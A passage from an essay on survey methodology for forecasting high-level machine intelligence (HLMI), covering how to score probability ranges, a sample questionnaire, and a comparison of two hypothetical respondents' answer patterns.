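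The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed way to score a range. With a single probability, a forecaster can lose points equal to the squared difference between their answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This rewards them for reporting what they believe. Suppose we extend the rule by averaging the scores of the two ends of a range. If the range has midpoint m and extends a distance d on each side, and the outcome is x, the average is:

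((x − m + d)² + (x − m − d)²) / 2 = (x − m)² + d²

If we score both ends of a probability range and average the results, the forecaster always loses more points than they would have by giving the midpoint alone. If we score only the end closer to the outcome, anyone who answers "0% to 100%" gets a perfect score every time, even though that answer contains no information.

A practical solution is to score the best guess and check the ranges separately. Across many events for which people put the lower end of their range at about 60%, at least about 60% should happen. For HLMI, the lack of a scoring rule for ranges matters little at first, because the team may have to wait decades to score a single probability too.

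### A short model questionnaire

The questionnaire below covers one event and is for respondents who have already read the event's definition. Questions 1 and 2 appear in random order, with unrelated questions between them.

1. How likely is it that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years?
2. In how many years will the probability that HLMI exists reach 10%, 50% and 90%? (Each box has a "never reaches this probability" option.)
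3. How likely is it that HLMI will *not* exist in 20 years?
4. For 20 years from now, what are the lowest and highest probabilities of HLMI you would be willing to defend, and what is your best guess? If only one number seems right, enter it each time.
5. What are the earliest and latest dates you would defend for a 50% probability, and what is your best guess?
6. How likely is it that HLMI will exist in 20, 40 and 80 years?
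7. How likely is it that HLMI will never exist?
8. (If any answers conflict.) These two answers don't fit together. Would you like to change one, change both, or keep both because each seems defensible?

Suppose Lena answers under the credal-set proposal by giving the smallest number that any of her candidates supports. Another respondent, Paul, has no firm view of when HLMI will arrive. When he sees a list of dates, he enters a low number, a middle one and a higher one.

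| Question | Lena | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10, 20 and 40 years | 18%, 34%, 56% | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| 50% date | 17 years | 20 years |
| Probability of no HLMI in 20 years | 44% | 70% |
| Lowest and highest probability for 20 years | 34%, 56% | 20%, 40% |
| Earliest and latest 50% date | 17, 34 years | 15, 30 years |
| Probability within 20, 40 and 80 years | 34%, 56%, 80% | 10%, 30%, 50% |
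| On seeing the conflict | Keeps both answers | Moves his 50% date to 40 years |

Their first two rows look much the same. Both put the 50% date at 20 years or less, and the chance of HLMI arriving within 20 years at only about one in three. If a survey asked nothing else, its results would not distinguish the two.

The new list of dates shows that Paul's answers depend on which dates he is offered. His probability for 20 years drops from 30% to 10% when 20 years becomes the first date on the list, while Lena's stays at 34%. Their ranges also differ. Lena's original probability is the lowest she would defend and her original date is the earliest, as the proposal predicts, whereas Paul's answers fall inside his ranges. Her probabilities of arrival and non-arrival add up to 78%, while his add up to 100%. Their reactions to the conflict are weaker evidence, since someone like Paul might also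 keep both answers to finish sooner.

The ranges would also help distinguish Lena from Ben, who has a single curve but stops too soon when searching upwards from zero. His two probabilities would also add up to less than 100%, but the lowest and highest values he enters for each should be the same.

Real answers will fit these patterns less neatly, and one person's answers could match either pattern by chance. The team should look at everyone who gives a range and count how many first gave a probability near the bottom of it and a date near the early end. If most did, respondents are probably reporting the edges of their ranges. If the first answers are scattered across the ranges, respondents are more likely to be picking a point on the spot. The team should define "near" before looking at the data.
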